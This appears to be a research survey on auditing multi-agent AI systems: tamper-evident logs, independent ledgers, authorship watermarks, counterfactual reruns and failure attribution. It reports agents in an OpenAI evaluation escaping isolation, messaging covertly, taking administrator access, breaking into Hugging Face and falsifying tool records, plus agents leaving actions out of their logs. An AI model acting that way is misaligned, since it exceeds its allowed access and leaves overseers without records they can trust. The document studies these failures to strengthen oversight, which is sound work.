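A signature can also influence an agent. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, Claude and Nvidia's Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a false claim came with a signature and delegated authority. The increase was similar for true claims, so the signature and authority made the models more likely to act without helping them distinguish true claims from false ones. Showing only a verified identity left the rates for Claude and Llama unchanged and reduced Nemotron's from 50% to 0%.

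### A perfect chain with a missing entry

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log for March is signed, its hash chain is intact, and it contains three emails. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. An auditor can't tell from the agent's log whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

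If an agent sends three approved emails and logs them, then sends a fourth without approval and doesn't log it, its log is identical to one in which it sent only the three. No check of the log alone can therefore confirm that a person approved every email. Better signatures would not help, because they cover only the entries that exist.

A claim that something never reached an agent is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose the retailer states that no text from unverified customers reached the Decider in November. One genuine record of such a text reaching the Decider that month would refute this. To confirm it, an auditor needs evidence that covers everything the Decider received that month, from a source that the retailer's agents and their operators don't control. When that evidence is missing, Zhao proposes that auditors answer "undecidable" and name the record that would have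 settled the question.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes one way to get an independent record. The software that runs an agent has to call a language model, so a separate process can sit between the two and copy every request and reply into its own ledger. A program then compares the ledger with the agent software's own log. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log was invented or rewritten.

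The researchers planted 28 omissions and inventions. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of them, while an automatic comparison with the outside log flagged all 28. The hash chain could not detect them because a program that writes a false entry can hash it as easily as a true one. The comparison had to be automatic, since *Hearsay* also reports that readers who were only given the ledger answered no better. Much of a ledger also consists of the agent's own words, and their presence there proves only that the agent wrote them.

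### What even careful logs miss

An auditor of the supplier's pipeline would have to consider at least five kinds of gap.

| What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the software cut or summarized before a model call | The software drops the last ten notes to fit the Analyst's context window | A copy of the exact request the model received |
| The history of a memory | The Reader retrieves "quality is declining" from an earlier run | The memory's source and date, and the earlier run's log |
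| The model's internal state | The numbers the Decider computed before it chose a word | The model's weights and the exact text it read |
| Steps at another company | The Analyst runs on a vendor's server | The vendor's log |
| Messages outside the recorded channels | The Reader leaves a file in a shared folder and the Decider opens it | A separate log of the folder |

An auditor can easily overlook the first gap, because anyone who finds all of the Reader's notes in the log will naturally assume that the Analyst read them all. A ledger between the software and the model would show that the Analyst did not, because it contains the request as the model received it.

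The same ledger would show a message from an unrecorded channel if the software passed it to the model, since an agent can only read messages that are in its context. It might not show who wrote the message or how it got there, and it wouldn't show what happened on the vendor's server.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for steps that happen at another company. The vendor gives the retailer a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a hash of the entry and a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version. The vendor can keep the entry private, but if it later changes the entry, the hash will no longer match. The retailer still depends on the vendor to produce the entry when an auditor asks for it, and to have logged the other relevant steps.

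Ordinary logs never contain the model's internal state. A researcher can largely recalculate it from the exact text if the model is open-weight. For a closed model, only the provider can do this, and only while it keeps that version.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers could reconstruct over six days at OpenAI's offices.

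They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their two main sources were a copy of the board's contents and roughly 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and could then reconstruct the order of the main events, how the agents divided the work, and many of the reasons agents gave for taking part.

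| What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board | The rest, partly because resets had erased pieces of transcripts |
| The messages on the main board | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, probably a small minority |
| Approximate times for individual actions | Exact times, except for 20 that OpenAI retrieved |
| Clear cases of falsified tool records, in over 7% of transcripts | Certainty that no agent had falsified records more subtly or edited them afterwards |

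The first figure comes from a check that other auditors could copy. METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The check works because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, but it can't detect a message missing from both.

The copy of the board may also have contained altered records, because OpenAI made it on July 20 and agents had obtained administrator access to the system that held the board by July 19. METR saw no successful deletion and thought edits were unlikely to have changed the record much, but it could not rule out edits. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the board's contents to an outside party from the start, the investigators could have ruled out later edits to anything those hashes covered.

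How OpenAI selected the transcripts also mattered. The investigators first had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a collection tends to overstate how many agents took part in the attack. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set.

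Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens, so AI agents did much of the analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident it would have noticed any.

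The investigation also shows how much a good record can establish about influence. One agent had become a coordinator, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received an assignment that came from it, directly or through others. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. This share measures how widely the coordinator's assignments spread, but not how many of those agents would have done the same work anyway. The investigators could not query the main model to find out because OpenAI had taken it out of use.

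### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes no log survives, for example because someone pasted a report into an email and deleted the original. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell from the text alone which agent wrote which passage, provided the engineers prepared for it.

Each agent gets a secret key. Whenever the agent chooses a token, its software uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. The changes look random to a reader, and accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics did not change significantly. An auditor who has all the keys can calculate, for each token, how well it fits each agent's pattern. One token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of 64:

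f(t, a) = (x₁(a) + x₂(a) + … + x₆₄(a)) / 64.

Here x₁(a) to x₆₄(a) are the scores of the 64 tokens starting at position t under agent a's key. The agent with the highest average score probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in how clearly one agent's average exceeds the others' suggests that another agent has taken over the writing.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. General-purpose models given the same text without the keys reached at most 32%. Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. The method also needs every agent's cooperation, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to remove or forge the signal.

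Even perfect attribution of authorship would not show which agent influenced a decision. If the final text is the Decider's explanation for dropping the supplier, the method should attribute all of it to the Decider, because the words carry the Decider's signal even when they restate the Analyst's argument. The Analyst might also have written nine-tenths of a report without changing its recommendation. Nian and colleagues note that the order of authors in a text need not match the order in which the agents communicated.

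### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the provider and the user monitor it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article lists specific records, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match.

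Articles 19 and 26 require providers, which develop these systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them at work, to store the automatic logs they control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. If the Analyst ran on a vendor's server, the retailer would not have to keep logs that only the vendor controlled.

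None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract is probably not a high-risk use, though using the same three agents to choose between job applicants would be.

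The standards that would fill in the details are also unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require audit records to be tamper-evident. But its minimum fields include the action an agent requested and leave out details such as the recipient, so a log could show that an agent sent an email without showing who it was sent to.

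Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require records that would show what influenced an agent's decision. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and weak oversight.

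A regulator might reach a similar conclusion about handoffs, since the Act requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. If a recruitment system relied on one agent's summary of each applicant, a decision would be hard to trace without that summary. But to measure influence, an auditor would also need to run the same model again, and the duty to keep logs for six months doesn't cover keeping the model available.

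### Privacy and cost

Text logs are cheap to store. If each run of the supplier's pipeline produced 200 kilobytes of logs and the retailer made 1,000 runs a day, six months of logs would take up about 36 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Analyzing the logs can cost far more. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate a few days of activity.

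Privacy is the harder problem, because a log of everything the agents read also contains whatever customers wrote about themselves. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible and favoring details such as times and versions over raw text. Wang and colleagues observe that this conflicts with the goal of making tampering detectable, since an auditor may need to check the text that was removed.

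The retailer could ease the conflict by putting only the hash of each comment in the chain and storing the comments separately. It could then delete a comment at a customer's request without breaking the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly proposes publishing hashes while keeping the sensitive records private. However, a plain hash doesn't hide a short text. The Decider's answer can only be "renew" or "do not renew", so anyone could hash both and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to the text before hashing it.

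After a comment is deleted, its hash still proves that the Reader received a particular text at a particular time, but the retailer can no longer rerun the Reader on that text to test whether the decision depended on it.

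## Can rerunning the system show what caused a decision?

If the retailer still has the text that its agents read, an auditor can restore the run, take out one input and see what the Decider does without it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software for such tests. It rebuilds the context an agent had at a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the run continue from there many times. To test the customer comments, the auditor would:

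1. Restore everything the Reader had received when it started, including the comments.
2. Remove the comments or replace them with others.
3. Run the pipeline from that point, say 100 times.
4. Restore the same context with nothing changed, and run that 100 times too.
5. Subtract one share of "do not renew" decisions from the other and report the difference with its margin of error.

For the supplier, the result was 20 percentage points, give or take 14.

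The fourth step is easy to skip because the log already contains one unchanged run. But the pipeline answers "renew" in 40% of runs even with the comments, so an unchanged rerun could easily flip a logged decision of "do not renew". If a single rerun without the comments gives "renew", the auditor therefore can't conclude that the comments caused the refusal. Mazhar and colleagues repeated some of their clean runs for the same reason.

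The unchanged reruns also have to start at the same step as the changed ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows why with a simulated chain of four steps, two of which have no connection to the outcome. Redrawing the irrelevant first step moved the average outcome 0.50 away from the logged one, as far as redrawing the most important step did. The irrelevant step seemed to matter only because the simulation then redrew every later step too. If both sets of runs start at the same step, chance affects the later steps equally in each, and the irrelevant step shows no effect.

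### What the auditor needs and what can go wrong

Mahale lists twelve requirements for a record that would support such tests. These are the main ones for a rerun.

| What to save | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and the exact input and output of each | The auditor has to restore the context before the step under test |
| The dated model version, its settings, and the software and hardware that ran it | A different version could decide differently |
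| What each tool returned, and when | Comments and files may have changed since |
| Which tools act on the outside world | A rerun must not email the supplier 100 times |
| The rule that turns an output into a decision | If a model judges the output, its randomness blurs the result |
| The random numbers behind each choice of token | They let the auditor repeat one particular run |

Engineers can save the random numbers with almost no overhead if they plan for it, but they can't add them afterwards. Mahale worked out the list from what the calculations require, and no company has yet tried to follow it.

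Even a complete record is of little use for rerunning a decision if the model is no longer available. OpenAI's standard interface stops accepting requests for a model once it has been shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several models, including a search version of GPT-4o dated 11 March 2025. After the shutdown, an auditor could not use that interface to rerun those models' decisions. A company that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy of it.

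Saved copies also help when web pages change, but only for pages that the original run opened. If the auditor reruns the system without the comments, the Reader might search for news articles about the supplier instead, and the log would contain no results for that search. The auditor would have to use today's web or invent a result. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real tools with side effects.

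Identical requests can also produce different outputs, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. Mahale cites a 2025 test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. The lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the differences mainly to varying load on the provider's servers, which changes how many requests they process together. With software that prevents this number from affecting the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. Shah found that repeated runs were also identical when a model on a local machine handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

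An auditor who has to use a provider's servers can at least measure how much the results vary by checking how often unchanged reruns match the original. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than this variation.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* shows how large that background can be. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions separately. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from its own first answer each time.

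| What the agent saw besides its own first answer | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a request to reconsider | 37.0% |
| The four other agents' answers | 46.9% |
| The four other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Almost half of the answers changed in the second condition, but most of those changes may have had little to do with the peers, since 37% of answers changed with no peer information at all. Someone who had run only the second condition might have attributed all of the changes to the peers. The mistake would have been worse with another model, Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers. The peers may have made that model more stable.

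The researchers compared what the same agent did in all three conditions, so they could separate spontaneous change from conformity and persuasion. They give these categories more cautious names because they describe patterns of answers rather than an agent's reasons.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when it reconsidered alone | Spontaneous change | 37.0% |
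| Kept its answer alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the answers | Conformity | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | Persuasion | 9.4% |
| Never changed | No visible influence | 32.4% |
| Any other pattern | Unclear | 2.8% |

Among the 3,277 pairs that were stable when the agent reconsidered alone, 960 fit the conformity pattern, or 29.3%.

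This rate depends on a single unchanged rerun for each pair, which is a weak test of stability. The agent changed its answer only after seeing the peers' answers in 1,094 pairs, and only when it reconsidered alone in 581. If the peers had no effect, these two numbers should be about equal, so chance could account for a good part of the 1,094. The rate could also be too low, because an agent that happened to change its answer alone could not count as conforming. Several unchanged reruns for each pair would give a better estimate.

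The wording of the control matters too. In a separate test, the researchers showed GPT-4o its earlier answers and asked it to answer again. It changed 8.8% of them, compared with 16.7% when asked to "reconsider". An unchanged rerun therefore has to use the same instructions as the changed one.

Peer influence did not improve the group's decisions. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Reading the reasoning corrected 107 group answers, made 107 correct ones wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Of the 487 apparent cases of persuasion, 146 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 166 did the reverse, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

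Reducing peer influence did not measurably improve accuracy either. The researchers predicted which fifth of the agent-question pairs were most likely to involve a switch to a peer's answer, and told the agents in those pairs not to change an answer merely because others disagreed. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to right by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0), so a small gain remains possible.

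The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group whose members had all answered correctly at first and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. The researchers needed the correct answers to select that group. The retailer doesn't have them for its supplier decisions, so it can't tell in advance which agents should ignore their peers.

### Two causes that are each enough

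Changing one input at a time can miss an influence completely. Suppose the retailer adds an Inspector agent that reads product tests. The Analyst and the Inspector both advise against renewal, and the Decider refuses if it receives at least one such message.

| Messages the Decider receives | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both | Do not renew |
| The Analyst's only | Do not renew |
| The Inspector's only | Do not renew |
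| Neither | Renew |

Removing either message changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time test gives each an influence of zero. Yet removing both reverses the decision.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the joint effect among the messages. The auditor imagines adding the messages one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each message with the average change it makes when added.

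| Order | Credit to the Analyst | Credit to the Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, then Inspector | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector, then Analyst | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two credits add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both messages.

Now suppose the Decider refuses only if both agents advise it. Removing either message then reverses the decision, so the one-at-a-time test gives each an influence of 1, and the total of 2 is twice the real effect. The Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, which divide the effect fairly but don't show whether removing one message would have been enough to save the contract. An auditor should therefore also report the decision for each combination of messages.

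Shah tested the calculation on a simulated failure that occurred only when two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The three values summed to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91, while the effects measured one step at a time summed to more than the total.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional message. Ten messages have 1,024 combinations, and running each 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs. Shah reduces the work by sampling orders at random. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a program that predicts which events are worth testing. On unfamiliar kinds of traces, its top five suggestions included 93% of the events that a full set of replays would have shown to have a large effect. The program does not yet cover systems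 whose runs vary by chance.

### Inputs the system would never meet

The Decider's instructions tell it to use the Analyst's summary. If an auditor deletes the summary, the Decider may answer "do not renew" just because something seems to be missing. The test would then measure the Decider's reaction to a gap that never occurs in normal use. Mahale avoids deletion for this reason.

A realistic replacement is usually better, but the choice of replacement also determines what the test measures.

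| What replaces the original summary | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of having this summary rather than none |
| A new summary of the same notes | The effect of the Analyst's choice of words in this run |
| A summary of notes on 40 randomly chosen comments | The effect of reading the lowest-rated comments first |
| The same summary with "scattered" instead of "persistent" | The effect of one word |

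*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, another method that uses realistic alternatives. C3 keeps the history before a decision fixed, draws alternative messages from one agent and compares what happens downstream.

Replacing the Analyst's summary with a newly drawn one does not work if the Analyst always writes the same summary from the same notes. The replacement is then identical to the original, so the measured effect is zero however much the Decider relied on the summary. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the replacement differed from the original, because a test in which it never differed cannot show whether the Decider relied on the summary.

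Even neutral-looking text can have an effect. One experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* kept a single peer's wrong answer the same and varied the text that accompanied it. The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates of adopting the wrong answer are probably higher than usual.

| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it |
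|---|---|---|
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| Filler that resembled reasoning but didn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% |

An auditor might use such filler to find out what the wrong argument contributed. The argument raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by 8.8 points compared with the filler and by 22.2 points compared with the bare claim, because the filler itself raised adoption. For DeepSeek the filler lowered adoption, so the argument's effect seems larger when measured against the filler (25.4 points) than against the bare claim (13.4 points).

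Auditors can also create unrealistic runs by changing an early step while keeping a later one the same. They might do this to separate an agent's direct influence from its influence through other agents. In Mahale's simulation, after a change to the most important step, the system would have produced the same later step only about one time in ten.

### From averages to a single decision

Suppose the auditor avoids all these problems and knows the two rates exactly. The Decider refuses in 60% of runs with the comments and in 40% without them. The supplier may still want to know whether the comments caused the refusal in its own case.

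*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both did occur. For the supplier, this is the chance that a run with the comments that ended in "do not renew" would have ended in "renew" without them. The two rates put bounds on this chance but do not give its exact value.

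To see why, imagine that every run has a definite outcome with the comments and another without them. Let a be the number of runs, out of 100, that end in refusal either way. With the comments, 60 runs end in refusal, so the number that do so only because of the comments is 60 − a. Without the comments, 40 end in refusal, so a can't be more than 40. It can't be less than zero either. The number of refusals that needed the comments must therefore be between 20 and 60, and dividing by the 60 refusals gives

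20 / 60 = 33% and 60 / 60 = 100%.

The table shows three possibilities, all of which fit the same two rates.

| | a = 40 | a = 20 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses only with the comments | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Refuses only without the comments | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Renews either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 33% | 67% | 100% |

More reruns would not narrow this range, because they would only measure the same two rates more precisely. With 100 runs on each side, the rates are uncertain too, and the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%.

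The calculation assumes that nothing else differed between the runs with and without the comments. Reruns meet this condition if the auditor decides which runs get the comments and changes nothing else. It also assumes that the original run worked the same way as the reruns, which would not be true if the provider had since updated the model.

If we also assume that the comments never turn a refusal into a renewal, the third row of the table must be zero, and the probability of necessity is exactly 33%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It might be reasonable if every comment were a complaint, but a few of the supplier's comments may contain praise that saves the contract in some runs.

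Courts have faced the same problem with diseases that have several possible causes. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 case in which a US federal court required evidence that silicone breast implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. If a cause doubles the risk, the lower limit is 50%. The comments raised the refusal rate by a factor of only 1.5, so they would fail this test. Failing it doesn't show that the comments probably made no difference, because the upper limit is still 100%.

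Knowing more about each case can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from additional measurements. For example, if the 100 runs concerned 100 different suppliers, half of which often delivered late, knowing which suppliers those were could narrow the range.

| Suppliers | Refusals with the comments | Refusals without the comments |
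|---|---|---|
| 50 that often delivered late | 50 | 40 |
| 50 that delivered on time | 10 | 0 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 |

None of the punctual suppliers would have lost its contract without the comments, so the comments were necessary for all 10 refusals in that group. Among the late suppliers, they were necessary for exactly 10 of the 50 refusals, or 20%. The overall rates are unchanged, but a supplier can now get a much more useful answer. Real groups will rarely be this clear-cut. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits differently, using partial knowledge of what affects what.

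### Reusing the same random numbers

With a language model, unlike with a patient in a court case, an auditor can sometimes repeat the chance events. The sampler, the part of the software that chooses each token, uses random numbers. If the retailer saved those numbers, the auditor can change the input and rerun the model with the same numbers.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a sampler uses one random number u between 0 and 1 to choose the Decider's whole answer. It could do this in at least two ways.

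| How the sampler works | With the comments | Without the comments | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not renew" always comes first | Refuses if u is below 0.6 | Refuses if u is below 0.4 | 33% |
| The more probable answer comes first | Refuses if u is below 0.6 | Renews if u is below 0.6 | 100% |

Both samplers produce refusals in 60% of runs with the comments and 40% without them, so no amount of data on how often each outcome occurs can show which sampler produced the data. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the same point with a choice among four options.

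If the log contains both the type of sampler and the random number u, the auditor no longer needs the range. Suppose the sampler always put "do not renew" first and u was 0.5. The Decider refused because 0.5 is below 0.6, but without the comments it would have renewed because 0.5 is above 0.4. The comments were therefore necessary in this run, whereas if u had been 0.3, the Decider would have refused even without them.

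If nobody saved the original random numbers, however, reusing random numbers in new reruns doesn't narrow the range for the original decision. The auditor would have to assume a sampler, and the result could be either 33% or 100% depending on which one they assumed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer likely random numbers from an existing text, but it also assumes a particular sampler.

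*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler built for this purpose and tests it with two small open-weight models. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and chooses the token with the highest total. When the input changes, it keeps the original token unless another has become relatively more likely. With only two possible answers, this design gives the lower limit, 33%. The sampler saves the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory. Reusing an ordinary seed is not enough, because the random numbers no longer line up if the changed input has a different number of tokens.

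Long texts are harder to repeat than single answers. Mahale simulated pairs of token choices from a list of 100,000 possible tokens, with probabilities that differed by 18%. An ordinary sampler with a shared random number chose the same token in 0.4% of cases, while the best possible method did so in 82%. The best method requires the probabilities from both runs, so engineers would have to save or recalculate them. Mahale hasn't tested either method on a real language model.

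Getting the same decision after changing an input and rerunning the system doesn't prove that the input had no influence. In about one in ten runs of Mahale's simulated chain, the most important step pushed the outcome in one direction directly and in the opposite direction through a later step. The two effects cancelled exactly, so changing the step made no difference to the outcome.

Shared random numbers can also reduce the number of samples needed to estimate averages. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that comparisons between models needed up to 75% fewer samples when the models used the same random numbers. The reduction might differ for one model given two different inputs.

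### Measuring influence while the system runs

Many of these problems arise because an auditor has to reconstruct a run months later. The retailer could avoid them by collecting comparisons while the model is still available and the files are current.

A simple first step is to record each agent's evidence-only judgement before it reads any messages. Hsu and colleagues used this judgement as a baseline in the recall experiment. The retailer could ask the Decider for a decision based on the contract file alone, then run it normally in a separate call. If the two decisions differ, either the summary or chance may have caused the change. Asking for the evidence-only judgement twice in a sample of runs would show how often it changes without any summary.

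The retailer could also withhold the Analyst's summary at random in a share of runs. Because the choice is random, runs with and without the summary should be alike in other respects on average. The difference between their decisions estimates the summary's average influence on the real mix of suppliers. As with a deleted summary, replacing the summary with a plausible alternative may be better than leaving a gap.

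A standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

Here d is the smallest shift worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the stances, a measure of how widely they vary. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d. Suppose the Decider gives its stance on a scale from −1 to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. To detect a shift of 0.1, the retailer would need

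2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 392,

or about 400 runs in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take four times as many.

The groups can differ in size. If the retailer withheld the summary in only 10% of runs, it would need about 220 runs without the summary and 1,960 with it. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take just over two days. Comparing influence across kinds of suppliers would take longer, because each kind needs its own sample.

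Withholding useful information could make some real decisions worse. The retailer could instead run the Decider twice on a sample of suppliers, with and without the summary, and act only on the decision made with it. This requires one extra model call per sampled supplier but harms nobody. It may also need fewer suppliers, because each supplier is compared with itself. If the two stances had a correlation of 0.5, about 200 pairs would be enough to detect a shift of 0.1.

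Model calls can be fairly cheap. The main experiments in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* used at least 40,000 calls and cost about $500. Calls with long documents or newer models could cost much more, and testing every message in a large group of agents would multiply the cost.

The retailer could also ask agents for their stance between steps to find out where an influence enters. The answers might show that the Decider favoured renewal after reading the contract file but no longer did after reading the summary. But asking can change an agent's later behaviour. When GPT-4o was asked the same question in three separate, identical calls, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When it was shown its earlier answer and asked to answer again, it changed only 8.8% of its answers. Seeing its earlier answer seems to have made the model more consistent, and a probe might likewise commit the Decider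 to a view before it has read everything.

The retailer can reduce this risk by asking the question in a copy of the Decider's context and then discarding the copy. If its software can't copy the context, the retailer can ask the question in a random half of the runs and compare the final decisions with those in the other half.

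## Can an auditor find the responsible step from the record?

An auditor who can't rerun the system has to work from the log alone. Most research on this task concerns failed runs. In failure attribution, a person or a model reads the log and identifies the agent at fault and the decisive step, commonly defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In 2025, researchers released Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and step. The best method they tried named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026). Some methods did worse than random guessing.

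### Better models and fuller records

Current models do much better on the same benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several of them directly for the decisive step. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on runs averaging 9 steps, with 52% right, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on runs averaging 29 steps, with 39%. Judging by the percentages, the test included only 28 of the longer runs, so one more right answer would have raised a model's score by 3.6 points.

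Other methods narrow the search before a model identifies the responsible agent and step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one such method is 72.3% accurate for the agent and 50.0% for the step. Identifying the agent is still easier, partly because an agent may act many times in a run and picking any of its steps identifies the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that every method it compares is more accurate for the agent than for the step.

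Small models may also contain information about the responsible step that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter runs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers found it in 48%. But the classifier, unlike the model, was trained on labelled failures, which may explain part of the difference.

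The record also limits what an auditor can find. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with records of the agents' inputs and outputs, along with their instructions and tools. They then had an AI agent investigate the runs, giving it different amounts of this material.

| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
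|---|---|---|
| The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Seeing the agents' inputs helps the investigator because an agent that ignored a warning can write the same thing as one that never received it. In all three conditions, the investigator was given the right answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full trace fell to 59% for identifying the responsible agent and 26% for identifying the step.

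Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialist agents. The investigator found 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run but only 8% of those that came early. A badly divided task can look reasonable until something goes wrong much later. An auditor tracing upstream influence has the same difficulty, because the influence may have entered several handoffs before the decision.

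### Checking how agents used their sources

Knowing where an agent got its information doesn't show which step introduced a mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A provenance graph, which records what each step used, would look the same if the program had returned the wrong towns and the agent had copied them.

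BLADE, a method from Guo and colleagues, works in three stages. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, checks whether the receiving agent used its most likely sources properly, and then has a model choose the decisive step from the whole run. On four sets of failures, adding the estimated dependencies changed accuracy in identifying that step by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the checks on source use raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in every set.

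These checks worked much better on errors that researchers had planted than on natural failures. A step that failed the check was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases in the runs with planted errors, but in only 11.9% of cases in the natural failures of Who&When.

### Planted faults are easier to find

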